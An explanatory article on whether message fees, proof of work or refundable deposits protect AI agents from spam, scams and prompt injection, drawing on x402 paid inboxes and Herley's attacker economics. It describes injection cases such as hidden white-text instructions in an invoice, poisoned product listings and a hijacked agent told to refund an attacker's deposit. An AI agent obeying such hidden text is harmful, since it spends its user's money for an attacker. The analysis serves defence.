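# Does charging for messages protect AI agents from prompt injection and scams?

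## What charging for messages means, and what it is supposed to stop

Charging for messages is a proposal for protecting AI agents from spam, scams and prompt injection. Before a message reaches the agent, its sender has to pay a fee, do a computation or leave a deposit. Supporters hope this will make such messages unprofitable to send. The idea comes from email, where engineers and economists have debated charging postage for decades.

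An AI agent is a language model that reads inputs and uses tools to do things such as send email, run code or make payments. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. Text from strangers enters through the same input.

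In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in an AI agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The attack is called an indirect prompt injection if the text comes from material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, document or email.

Suppose a bakery has an assistant that reads its mailbox, checks each invoice against the order, and pays it. Three things can then go wrong. The first is flooding, where 50,000 advertisements arrive on the same morning and the flour supplier's bill waits behind them. The second is deception, where someone writes in the supplier's name to say that it has changed banks, and the assistant pays the wrong account. The third is takeover, where an invoice contains, in white letters on a white page, an instruction for any software that reads it to skip the check and pay.

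Flooding is an attack on an agent's capacity to read messages. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) models an agent with limits on how many messages it can read per step and how many tokens (word fragments) fit in its context, the text it can consider at once. Each message costs money to read and pushes something else out of the context. Message overload can do damage even without an attacker. In the paper's simulation, an agent running 20 meeting negotiations with a full memory dropped the oldest replies first, and 97% of its proposals repeated times that others had already rejected.

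Deception gives the agent or its user a false belief. The bakery's assistant does what its owner would want if the false premise were true. Takeover lets an attacker use the permissions the user has lent the agent, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the power to pay makes a successful injection more costly. Nylas, a company that sells email access to developers, explains in a guide for builders of email agents that injection works because the model can't tell the data it should summarize from a command hidden in that data.

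The line between deception and takeover is blurry. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) includes a recipe for test messages that contain no typical injection phrases, no forged approval from the user and no words addressed to the AI. The messages rely only on context, for example by suggesting that a real person is waiting or that sending the file merely completes the task. An agent that gives in does what the attacker wanted without receiving anything that looks like an order.

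A charge per message costs heavy senders the most. Flooding takes many messages, but a scam or prompt injection may need only one convincing lie or hidden instruction.

### Four ways to charge

The simplest charge is a message fee that the sender pays and the recipient keeps. This compensates the recipient for their attention, but it also gives them a reason to tolerate junk. Someone who owns both the sending and receiving accounts can avoid the charge, since they are paying themselves.

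Destroying the fee closes that loophole. The Ethereum blockchain does this with the base part of its transaction fees. The sender still pays, and any gain is spread thinly over everyone else holding the currency. *CentMail*, by Goel, Hofman and colleagues, proposes a version for email that gives the money to charity instead, so that neither the recipient nor the mail carrier profits from letting spam through.

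With proof of work, the sender performs a computation that takes much more work to do than to check. The sender uses electricity and machine time, but nobody receives a payment. Hashcash is the best-known version for email. InboxAPI, an email service for agents, requires proof of work when someone opens an account, so the burden falls on creating identities more than on sending messages.

A refundable deposit costs an honest sender little beyond the temporary use of the money. In the design that Sreedhar and colleagues study, a deposit moves a message ahead of others in the queue but doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The sender gets the deposit back if the recipient reads and answers the message, and forfeits it otherwise. Of the four charges, this is the only one whose final amount depends on how the recipient judges the message. But the recipient can judge the message only after reading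 it, and an agent persuaded by a scam will normally answer, so the successful scammer gets the deposit back.

Other designs leave the judgment to someone else. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation have proposed a two-part deposit for people who use AI models anonymously, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Ethereum developers propose system to use AI chatbots privately*. One part deals with users who try to spend the same ticket twice, and is governed by fixed mathematical rules. Users can lose the other part if they break the provider's policy, for instance by sending jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules. This puts a price on hostile content, but it applies to users attacking a model provider, not to strangers attacking somebody's agent, and the provider still has to recognise the attack.

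*StarveSpam* (2025), a paper on spam in blockchains that anyone can join, reviews fees, proof of work and stakes, and concludes that they make large-scale spam costly but "do not differentiate intent or reputation". When demand is high, a well-funded attacker can price out honest users. The paper cites Bitcoin's 2015 "stress test", a spam campaign that showed adversaries may spend hundreds of bitcoins just to degrade a service. So a fee may not stop flooding by an attacker whose goal is to cause damage rather than make sales.

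### One paid message, step by step

Most of the newer schemes for agents rely on x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. The web's standards have long included a status code, "402 Payment Required", that their designers reserved for future use. Colson's *The New World of Machine-to-Machine Payments* compares x402 to a vending machine, where the buyer puts in the exact money and gets the item without needing an account or a cashier. The American crypto exchange Coinbase introduced the protocol in May 2025, and in July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that an x402 Foundation had taken it over.

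Ben Milne, who runs a paid contact address for agents on a personal website, has published the whole exchange:

1. An agent sends a request to the contact address with no payment attached.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currencies it accepts and a list of the fields that a message should contain.
3. The agent's wallet signs a permit to transfer the sum in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. The agent then repeats the request with the signature and the message.
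4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a company that verifies it, makes the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's transaction charge (the "gas").
5. The server stores the message and returns a receipt.

The payment details travel in headers, the labelled lines that accompany web requests and replies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the server sends the price in `PAYMENT-REQUIRED`, the agent answers with its signature in `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE`, and the server returns a receipt in `PAYMENT-RESPONSE`. No human has to approve the payment, according to *Pay for services with x402*, a guide from Base, the blockchain that carries most of this traffic. The checks cover the payment but not the wording of the message, so a message with a hidden instruction still goes through if its signature is valid.

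Payments as small as postage are clearly feasible. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis in which the running total of x402 payments on Base passed 138 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in the middle of 2025. Over 87% of these payments were for less than ten cents.

Payment counts are much weaker evidence of demand. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 2026. It classed 21% as fictitious, mostly wallets paying themselves, and another 64% as transfers within clusters of linked wallets. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached an identifiable independent service, though up to $20.3 million could not be proven to be manufactured. Because facilitators pay the gas fees, anyone can inflate the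 count almost for free.

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, searched more broadly and found a similar pattern. He counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. After he removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. Hodge acknowledges that his tests may miss agents that repeatedly pay one service the same price. None of these counts isolates payments for messages, which are presumably a small fraction of the total.

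### Paid inboxes and their makers' case

Charging for messages is meant to stop bulk senders, who can profit from a very low success rate because sending costs almost nothing. A small fee should make bulk sending unprofitable while barely affecting honest senders, who write few messages and care about each one. In an example from Brave New Coin's *The Economics of Attention in Crypto*, a scammer spends $400 to send 100,000 fake text messages at $0.004 each. If ten people lose $1,000 apiece, the return is 2,400%. At ten cents per message, the same scam would make no profit.

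Milne adds a reason specific to agents. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out software, would shut out the agents he wants to hear from, and credit cards assume a human. His price is $1, "High enough to make spam uneconomical" and trivial for a legitimate agent. In his small trial, the inbox showed seven messages, each paid for at $0.10 instead of $1, and two of the four he lists for June 13, 2026 came from a sender called "e2e-test-agent". Humans can still reach him free on LinkedIn or X. He also keeps the messages in a database that he reads himself, on the principle that a message should not be able to do anything else. This protects against takeover, but the protection doesn't depend on the charge.

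The messaging service OC Chat charges only strangers. Under OC's *Postage (pay-to-reach)*, a first message from someone outside the recipient's contacts must carry proof of a payment over Lightning, a network for small, fast Bitcoin payments. The recipient sets the minimum and receives the money directly. The documentation's example is 100 satoshis, a millionth of a bitcoin. The recipient's software checks, among other things, that the payment went to the right person and that nobody has used it before. A message that fails goes into a "Requests" folder rather than being deleted. Under the slogan "Attention is priced, not filtered", OC offers postage as a remedy for spam.

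AIBTC is a network on which agents hold Bitcoin wallets. Its *Full Documentation* lists a price of 100 satoshis for each new message, paid to the receiving agent, and presents the charge as a way for agents to earn money. Replies are free, and a sender can normally make one request every ten seconds. skills.sh's *Inbox Skill* gives a limit of 500 characters per message, which is long enough for an injected instruction.

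Smaller experiments apply the same idea to ordinary email. Niko Black, who built a service called TANSTAAFL, argues that spam is an economic problem, not a technological one. The service automatically sends strangers an invoice for 100 satoshis, which Black puts at about eight cents, and delivers their email once they pay. At the time of one post, every stranger who had tried it had been stopped by the payment request, and "nobody's paid yet". Rythm's *Open Protocols* describes a token worth a few cents that a sender attaches to a normal email. It argues that existing checks confirm who sent a message but not whether the recipient wants to hear from that sender.

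Ultra Dune, which describes itself as an AI agent that builds things, charges one cent per message and predicts that a recruiter will pay it but a "Nigerian prince" won't. A reader, Francisco Perez, objected in a comment that paying a cent shows a sender is willing to pay, not that the sender is legitimate, and that phishing aimed at valuable accounts earns far more than a cent per success. The objection seems right, and it also weakens Brave New Coin's example, which assumes a scammer needs 10,000 messages per victim.

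Most of these makers promise relief from flooding, and Ultra Dune and Brave New Coin also promise relief from deception. The makers hardly mention takeover, and InboxAPI treats it as a separate problem. It uses proof of work and sending quotas against spam, but for takeover it labels each incoming email to show the agent how far to trust the sender. Nylas recommends defences that limit the agent: its code should refuse to write to unapproved addresses, it should have no sending tool unless it needs one, and a human should approve risky actions.

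### The routes that text takes to an agent

An uncharged route is any way for an attacker's text to reach the agent without anyone being asked to pay. Even an agent with a well-designed paid inbox has many of these routes.

| Route | Does a charge on the inbox cover it? |
|---|---|
| First message from a stranger to the paid address | Yes |
| Message from a saved contact, or from a thief using the contact's account | No, if contacts write free |
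| Reply to a message that the agent sent | No, if replies are free |
| Unpaid message in a "Requests" folder | Only while the agent leaves the folder unread |
| The user's ordinary email and social media accounts | No |
| Documents that the user hands over | No |
| Web pages and product listings | No |
| Public registries, such as directories of names and wallets | No |
| Data and answers that the agent buys | No |

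Ordinary email still has few barriers to sending. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier published a message from an agent that said it had given itself a working email identity without a domain, payment card or phone number. Receiving servers accepted six of its seven outgoing messages.

Shopping agents have to read product listings, which can contain hostile text. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system that secures each purchase with cryptographic signatures. Hostile text in product descriptions still spread from agent to agent, swayed product rankings and exposed sensitive data, because the signatures protected the payment but not the reasoning that led to it. *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Is Not Convinced AI Agents Are Ready* (Basu, 2026) reports a similar worry from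 Buterin that malicious data in the Ethereum Name Service, a registry that links readable names to wallet addresses, could trick an agent into sending money.

When an agent uses x402 to buy data or another model's answer, it pays the party whose text it is about to read, which is the reverse of the proposal. An attacker who sells poisoned data therefore collects a fee for each delivery.

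## When a fee makes an attack unprofitable

An attacker who wants money will keep sending messages as long as the average message brings in more than it costs. Let p be the chance that a message succeeds and V the payoff, meaning what one success is worth to the attacker. The attacker pays a fee f per message and spends c on everything else, such as finding targets, writing the text and turning the loot into cash. The average message brings in p times V, so the attack pays when

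pV > f + c

Subtracting c from both sides gives the break-even fee, pV − c. Any higher fee makes the attack lose money on average. But the fee must also stay below what a message is worth to an honest sender, or it keeps out the people the agent is supposed to hear from. If the break-even fee is above that level, no fee can make the attack unprofitable without also keeping out honest senders.

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley starts from the same condition in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016). He averages the gain over all attempts, including failures, and counts the cost of finding victims and getting the money out. V is therefore what the attacker keeps, which may be much less than the victim loses. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules" to forward the money by an irreversible route. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this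 kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. An agent that pays in digital tokens may let the thief skip the mules, which would raise the break-even fee.

Two examples with invented numbers show how far apart break-even fees can be.

| | Bulk scam | Rare theft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Payoff (V) | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Average takings per message (pV) | $0.001 | $200 |
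| Other cost per message (c) | $0.0002 | $5 |
| Break-even fee (pV − c) | $0.0008 | $195 |

Without a fee, the bulk scammer makes $800 on a million messages. A fee of a tenth of a cent per message turns that into a $200 loss, while someone who writes to 20 strangers a month pays two cents. The thief, who might be trying to redirect a large invoice payment, still makes $194 per message after paying a $1 fee. The fee would have to reach $195 to remove that profit, and a flour supplier won't pay that much to introduce itself to a bakery.

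Fees between those extremes can make things worse. At $50 per message, most honest strangers would stop writing but the thief would continue, so a larger share of the remaining messages would be hostile. If the agent or its owner also treated payment as a sign of good faith, p would rise.

The same condition determines how effective the other defences have to be. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) derives it in a model of attackers and defenders who copy whatever strategy earns more. In that model, attacks on a defended target become unprofitable once the chance of blocking one exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the attack's cost to its benefit. For the rare theft, defences would have to hold attackers to one success in 40,000 messages without a fee. A $1 fee relaxes that only slightly, to about one in 33,000.

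### Whom attackers choose when every target costs something

The calculation above treats all targets alike, but attackers can choose whom to target. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets much less than doubles the total cost, as with bulk phishing email. An attack is non-scalable if its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets, as it does when someone has to research each victim. Herley points out that even a small cost per target keeps an attack from being scalable, and mentions charging for email as a way to impose one.

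An attacker who pays for every target can't reach many. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares such attackers with those who send messages in bulk. In one illustration, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each target reaches 386 people for $2,800, the amount that a spam campaign earned from 350 million emails. Personalised messages fool more people, but not enough to make up the difference. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalised phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients, only 4.5 times the 16% fooled by generic ones.

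The targeted attacker therefore needs richer victims. If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker who takes 1,000 times as much from each victim still needs ten times the success rate to earn the same. Targeting works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are. Most people are not visibly rich, and Herley thinks this explains why so many careless users never come to harm. By the same logic, a message fee should protect agents that guard little of value. It would give less protection to an agent with a large balance in a wallet on a public blockchain, where anyone can look it up.

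*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) calculates when attacking everybody is profitable. A fraction d of the population is viable, meaning that attacking one of them yields a net gain G. Attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attack, C. Attacking everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. This is the break-even condition again, with d as the chance of success and G + C as the payoff.

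An attacker who would lose money by attacking everyone may still profit by attacking only the best prospects. In Herley's model, the attacker scores each person on observable traits, such as job or address, and attacks those above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the attacker wastes less money on people who yield nothing but misses more real victims. The most profitable threshold rises with the cost per attack.

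We can work out what a fee would do from Herley's curve for a fairly good scoring method, which ranks a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, of which 1,000 would fall for an attack, and the attacker gains $10 from each one that does.

| Cost per message | Result of writing to everyone | Vulnerable agents the attacker picks | Other agents the attacker picks | Profit from picking |
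|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Breaks even | 818 | 1,638 | about $5,700 |
| $5.50 | Loses $45,000 | 340 | 117 | about $900 |

The dollar amounts are invented, but the shares of each group come from Herley's curve. A $4.50 fee makes the indiscriminate attack unprofitable and cuts hostile messages by 81%, but successful attacks fall by only 58%. A fee above the average break-even point therefore doesn't stop an attacker who can tell good targets from bad ones.

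In the Nigerian scam, by contrast, the first email costs almost nothing, and most of the scammer's effort goes into the long correspondence with anyone who replies. Herley suggests that scammers tell an absurd story on purpose, so that only the most gullible people answer and the scammer doesn't waste weeks on someone who backs out at the end. A fee on first messages would make this method much more expensive. At one cent per message, and with one real victim per 100,000 recipients, the scammer would pay $1,000 in fees to find each victim.

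Costs per target also expose attackers to bad luck. In Herley's example, an attacker spends $20 per attempt, succeeds once in a thousand attempts and starts with $10,000. The attacker has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Even an attack that is profitable on average may be too risky for someone with a small budget or someone who can't tell an unlucky streak from a bad plan.

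Herley also proposes decoys, fake targets that look promising but yield nothing. Decoys lower the density of real victims. When that density is already very low, a tenfold drop can cut the number of victims more than a thousandfold. Decoys would work well with a paid inbox, since a decoy agent could collect the fee from everyone who attacked it.

Much of this protection depends on tailored attacks being expensive, and language models have made them cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that attackers used to choose between tailoring an attack to one valuable target and using a generic attack on millions of ordinary ones. A model that can read each victim's files and adapt the attack lets them tailor attacks to millions of targets. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that carries out a full extortion attack, including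 a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files, for about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. This should make smaller victims worth attacking, according to the paper.

In the formula, a lower c means a higher break-even fee. Suppose a tailored attack used to cost $20 in labour and now costs $0.70 in computing. A fee would have to be $19.30 just to bring the attacker's cost back to $20.

### Repeated attempts

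Many attackers try more than once. Suppose an attacker makes up to k attempts, stops after a success, and has the same independent chance p each time. The expected profit is the expected number of attempts multiplied by the expected profit on each one:

[1 − (1 − p)^k] / p × (pV − f − c)

The part before the multiplication sign is always positive, so persistence increases the profit or loss from an attack without changing the break-even fee. Persistence still matters a great deal to the victim, because the thief in the earlier example has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

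The assumption that p is constant is doubtful, because attackers learn from failures. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, tested its training against attackers who could adapt. The training raised the average number of queries to the target in a successful attack from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages leave out money spent on attacks that never succeeded.

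They still give a sense of scale for c. If every query were a paid message, a one-cent fee would add $2.27 to the cost of a successful attack on the trained model, while the training added about $29. A $1 fee would add $227, which could stop an attacker trying to steal a few hundred dollars but not one trying to steal $200,000.

### Practising in private

An attacker may not have to pay for those 227 queries. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), a paper on attacks that slow down the servers running language models, distinguishes three ways to prepare a hostile prompt. The attacker can craft it on a substitute model and transfer it to the real one, query the real one repeatedly, or write an ordinary request that needs no tuning. Only the second method requires the attacker to pay for every attempt.

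Someone who knows which model an agent uses can set up a similar agent, attack it until something works, and then send the finished message to the real inbox. Call the cost of this practice F and the chance that the finished message works on the real agent t. Sending it to n agents pays if

n(tV − f − c) > F

The fee now applies only to the n final messages, because it can't be charged for practice on the attacker's own machine. With a $1 fee and one target, the attacker pays $1 instead of $227. The attacker usually can't copy the real agent's private instructions, tools or memory, so t will be lower than the success rate on the copy.

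The fixed cost F also gives attackers a reason to target many victims. Carlini and colleagues use a similar formula, in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of development. If thousands of people run nearly identical agents, an attacker can spread a high preparation cost over all of them.

### One message that many agents read

A fee per message deters attacks even less when one message reaches many agents. If N agents read it, the attack is profitable when NpV > f + c, so the break-even fee grows almost in proportion to N.

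*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) gives an example of deception on this scale. The attacker posts one false item, such as a report that a chief executive has been arrested, to a news feed that trading agents read. In the paper's simulations on past market data, a false item caused about $16,000 of trading per agent. The paper estimates that the attacker would make about $10 per agent by trading ahead of them, but it measured the forced trading, not this profit. Posting the item costs almost nothing, and the cost doesn't rise with the number of victims.

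With those figures, a $50 posting fee would stop the attack if four agents read the feed, but not if six did. With a thousand readers, the fee would have to exceed $10,000. Charging for each reader would make the original calculation apply again, but news feeds and websites don't normally work that way.

### Fees that rise with each attempt

A fee that doubles with each message from the same sender limits how many times an attacker will try. If the first message costs one cent, the fifteenth costs $163.84 and the sixteenth costs $327.68. The thief in the earlier example would stop after the fifteenth, because the next fee is above $195. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, fifteen attempts give a 1.5% chance, compared with 63% for a thousand attempts at a flat price. An honest sender who writes three times pays seven cents in total.

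Raising the fee for repeat messages depends on recognising the same sender. An attacker who can open a new account for less than the next increase will do so and start again at one cent, so the price of a new account limits how high the fee can effectively go. The alternative is to raise the price for all strangers when an inbox gets busy. Attackers can't avoid that increase by opening new accounts, but one rich sender can make the inbox too expensive for everybody else.

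The effect of a fee is easier to predict when attackers compete for the same prize. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) models automated traders that fill fast blockchains with speculative transactions, most of which fail, in search of a profitable trade. A higher minimum fee reduces the number of attempts without anyone having to identify which transactions are spam. In a simplified version, each attempt has an equal chance at a $10 prize, so traders keep adding attempts until their total cost reaches $10. Raising the cost of an attempt from one cent to ten cents therefore cuts the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100, although someone still wins the prize.

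In BU Today's *how to kill spam dead in its tracks*, the economist Marshall Van Alstyne discussed plans by Yahoo and AOL to sell bulk mailers direct access to inboxes. He expected less fraudulent mail but more unsolicited advertising. If payment gets a message past the filters, advertisers who earn a decent return will buy more access.

### Attackers who do not seek profit

Herley leaves out attackers who aren't after money. Carlini and colleagues also set them aside, after listing some of their motives: curiosity, ideology (as when hackers defaced the US Justice Department's website in 1996), disruption, the theft of trade secrets and national security. For these attackers, V is whatever they are willing to spend, which can't be determined from market prices.

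A fee limits how many messages an attacker can send on a fixed budget. A saboteur with $10,000 can send 100,000 messages at ten cents each but only 10,000 at a dollar each, so the higher fee could keep the saboteur from overwhelming an inbox that can handle 10,000 messages but not 100,000. A fee does much less to prevent an attacker from taking over an agent. An intelligence service that wants the contents of one mailbox may need only a few messages and won't care whether they cost a dollar or a hundred.

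### Deposits and the chance of losing them

If a sender pays a refundable deposit D and forfeits it with probability q, the expected charge is qD. An attack is profitable when pV > qD + c, so the break-even deposit is (pV − c)/q.

A deposit can cost honest senders much less than a fee, because q can be high for attackers and low for honest senders. In the rare theft example, a fee would have to exceed $195. If the recipient catches 80% of the hostile messages, a deposit of about $244 is enough. If the recipient holds deposits for 60 days and wrongly keeps 1% of honest ones, an honest sender loses about $2.44 on average, plus $4 in interest at 10% a year. The total of about $6.44 is probably still too much for a first message from a stranger, but it is far below $195.

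The gain depends on how often the recipient detects hostile messages. If they catch only 5%, the deposit has to be $3,900, and the same honest sender pays more than $100 in expected losses and interest. Raising the deposit a little doesn't make up for being unable to recognise attacks.

### The attention-bond argument

The best-developed case for deposits, *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006), predates AI agents. It proposes an "attention bond", a deposit that a stranger must send with a first message. The recipient announces the minimum amount, reads the message, and alone decides whether to keep the money. Known contacts can write without a bond.

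They argue that a sender knows what a message says and what it's worth to them, but the recipient learns its value only by reading it. When sending is free, people send everything that benefits them, including messages that waste the reader's time. A bond makes them consider the reader's reaction, because they expect to lose more on messages the reader won't like.

Loder and colleagues compare bonds with a flat tax and with a hypothetical perfect filter. The tax charges welcome and unwelcome senders the same. The filter blocks anything the reader would rather not get, even when the sender would be willing to compensate them. If a message is worth $1 to the sender and causes the reader five cents' worth of annoyance, a bond lets it through and leaves both better off. Bonds can therefore work better than even a perfect filter in some conditions.

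Letting recipients set the price can block messages worth sending. Suppose the most any sender gains from a message is $1, and the average message leaves the recipient 20 cents worse off. If senders' and recipients' values are spread evenly and the recipient always keeps the bond, the paper's formulas show that a 60-cent bond is best for the recipient, while a 20-cent bond is best for senders and recipients combined. The higher bond blocks messages worth between 20 and 60 cents to their senders.

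Why would anyone give the money back? Loder and colleagues offer several reasons:

- Returning a bond shows that the recipient wants to continue the relationship.
- A reputation for returning bonds attracts senders who couldn't afford to lose them.
- Recipients may have to compete for senders with limited time.
- Two people who write to each other often can save themselves the trouble of posting and collecting bonds.

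The paper also mentions giving forfeited bonds to a charity or the government, so that recipients have no reason to condemn honest messages. *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (Joseph and Thevaranjan, 2008) discusses a version in which an intermediary holds the bond.

The argument rests on assumptions that matter for agents. New identities can be easy to create, but impersonating an existing contact has to be prohibitively hard, or attackers will pose as friends, who can send messages for free. More importantly, recipients must be able to tell whether a message was good or bad after reading it. Loder and colleagues count phishing and viruses as unwanted messages, along with untargeted advertising and hate mail, but a reader fooled by a phishing message will return the bond to the attacker.

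They also discuss senders who gain so much from the few people who respond that they can afford to lose bonds on those who aren't interested. In their model this is acceptable because the completed transactions are worth more than the wasted attention. That may be right for trade, but a thief's gain is the victim's loss, so a sender's willingness to risk bonds is not evidence that the message will benefit the recipient.

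### When a hijacked agent decides on the refund

Loder and colleagues had human readers in mind. Letting an AI agent judge the messages it reads creates a further problem. The reasoning below is based on the deposit arithmetic and is not a result from their paper.

Suppose an injection takes control of the agent with probability p. The same hidden text can tell the agent to return the deposit. The attacker then loses the money only when the injection fails and the agent notices it. If the agent notices a fraction q of failed injections, the expected loss is (1 − p)qD, and the break-even deposit becomes

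(pV − c) / [(1 − p)q]

With a payoff of $1,000, negligible other costs and q at 50%, the results are:

| Chance that the injection succeeds | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about $20 |
| 20% | $500 |
| 90% | $18,000 |
| 100% | No deposit is large enough |

The deposit is a plausible extra barrier if the agent usually resists injection, but if the agent usually gives in, the attacker gets the deposit back along with whatever they steal.

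A smaller deposit is enough if the agent doesn't control the refund. If an independent check also catches half of the successful injections, the $18,000 deposit in the table falls to $1,800. The check could be a person who looks at what the agent did, or a fixed rule that withholds the refund after a payment to an unfamiliar account. It shouldn't be another language model that reads the same message, since the attacker may be able to hijack that too. Delaying the refund also helps against deception. A bakery that has paid a false supplier will find out when the real one asks for its money, which is too late if the deposit was refunded immediately.

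An attacker could also open an inbox that requires a $5 deposit for each message from a stranger, make a hijacked agent write to it 200 times, and keep the $1,000. The same attack works with a message fee that goes to the recipient. An agent that can pay to send messages therefore needs a spending limit that text in its inbox can't change.

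## Hashcash and paid email: the calculations and the dispute

Engineers worked through most of the arguments about charging for messages while trying to stop email spam, mainly between 1992 and 2011. The earliest schemes required computing time from senders instead of money, because nobody had a cheap way to collect a cent from a stranger.

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor made the first proposal to require computation from email senders. *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 2003) describes the basic scheme. If the recipient has already agreed to hear from the sender, the email goes through as usual. Otherwise, the sender's computer has to solve a moderately hard problem and attach the answer, which the recipient checks. The problem depends on the message and the recipient, so a spammer can't reuse one answer for a million emails.

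Adam Back independently came up with a similar idea and released a working program, hashcash, in 1997. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a later version, in which the sender takes a text containing the recipient's address and the date, adds a number, and computes the hash. If the result doesn't begin with enough zeros, the sender changes the number and tries again. The recipient can check the finished stamp by computing a single hash. Including the address makes the stamp useless for any other recipient. The recipient also keeps a list of used stamps to detect reuse, and the date shows which entries are old enough to delete.

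Each bit of a hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the chance that the first k bits are all zero is 1 in 2^k, and the sender needs 2^k attempts on average. For 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 hashes. The computer in Back (1997), *hash cash postage implementation*, computed 7,274 hashes per second, so a 20-bit stamp would have taken it about 2.4 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the sender's work without adding to the recipient's. By chance, about one stamp in 20 takes more than three times the average.

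Back suggested that people reject any email without a 20-bit stamp or one cent of electronic cash, and predicted that this "would put spammers out of business overnight". His computer would have needed four and a half years to make a million such stamps, but a thousand computers of the same kind could have made them in 40 hours.

Back also saw that an attacker could spend a year computing stamps for a single day and then use them all at once. He suggested adding something unpredictable to the text used to compute each stamp, such as that week's winning lottery numbers. If the sender and recipient are connected at the same moment, a simpler fix is for the recipient to set a fresh puzzle for each request and make the puzzles harder when traffic is heavy. Email doesn't work this way, but most services for AI agents do, so stockpiling should be easier to prevent there.

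### Laurie and Clayton's calculation

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) tried to calculate from real figures how hard the puzzle has to be. They wanted to cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email. The best commercial filters already cut it to 6%, and Laurie and Clayton thought that rebuilding the whole email system should achieve more.

People sent about 72 billion emails a day in mid-2004, of which 65% were spam. That left 25 billion legitimate emails, or roughly 100 for each of the world's 260 million internet computers. Laurie and Clayton exempted mailing lists, which they put at 40% of legitimate email, because a list can't solve a separate puzzle for every subscriber. The average computer therefore sent about 60 non-exempt emails a day.

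They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and a connection cost another 50 cents. To make a profit of $100 a day from 100 machines, a spammer needs $1 from each on top of those costs, so each machine has to bring in $2 a day.

At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, a spammer had to send 40,000 emails per machine per day to earn the necessary $2. A puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds would prevent that. But if the puzzle made spam scarcer, spammers could charge more, and they had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. Laurie and Clayton checked whether advertisers could afford that price. About 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale, so an advertiser would pay $33.33 per sale. This was plausible, because mortgage leads were worth $50 and some sellers of fake medicines charged $59.95 for pills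 that cost them $2.50. At the higher price, a spammer would earn $2 from 2,000 emails a day, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

Spammers would buy fast computers, while honest people would use whatever they had. Puzzles that depend on memory instead of processor speed narrow the gap, but the best of them still took four times as long on the slowest machines as on the fastest. If the fastest machines were limited to 2,000 emails a day, someone with a slow computer could send only 500, about eight times the average of 60.

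The second calculation assumed that spammers don't pay for computers, which Laurie and Clayton considered more realistic. Viruses had given criminals control of huge numbers of home computers, with estimates for MyDoom alone ranging from half a million to three million. Even the owner of an infected computer would find it hard to notice that it was solving puzzles in the background. Their figures imply the following for a spammer with a million hijacked computers:

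| Time per puzzle | Emails per computer per day | Spam per day from a million hijacked computers | Spam relative to honest email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 seconds | 20,000 | 20 billion | 80% |
| 43 seconds | 2,000 | 2 billion | 8% |
| 346 seconds | 250 | 250 million | 1% |
| 58 minutes | 25 | 25 million | 0.1% |

The 43-second puzzle would do slightly worse than the filters people already had. Reaching 1% would take almost six minutes per email, and reaching 0.1% would limit a legitimate sender's computer to 25 emails a day, less than half the number an average one sends.

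Some people also send far more email than the average. Laurie and Clayton counted the emails that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one weekday. Most sent fewer than 60, but 1.56% sent more than 240, which is more than the six-minute puzzle would have allowed. Counted by the hour, the puzzles would have affected more customers, because people switch on their computer, send a batch of emails and switch it off again. The six-minute puzzle would have delayed 13% of customers and the 43-second one 5%.

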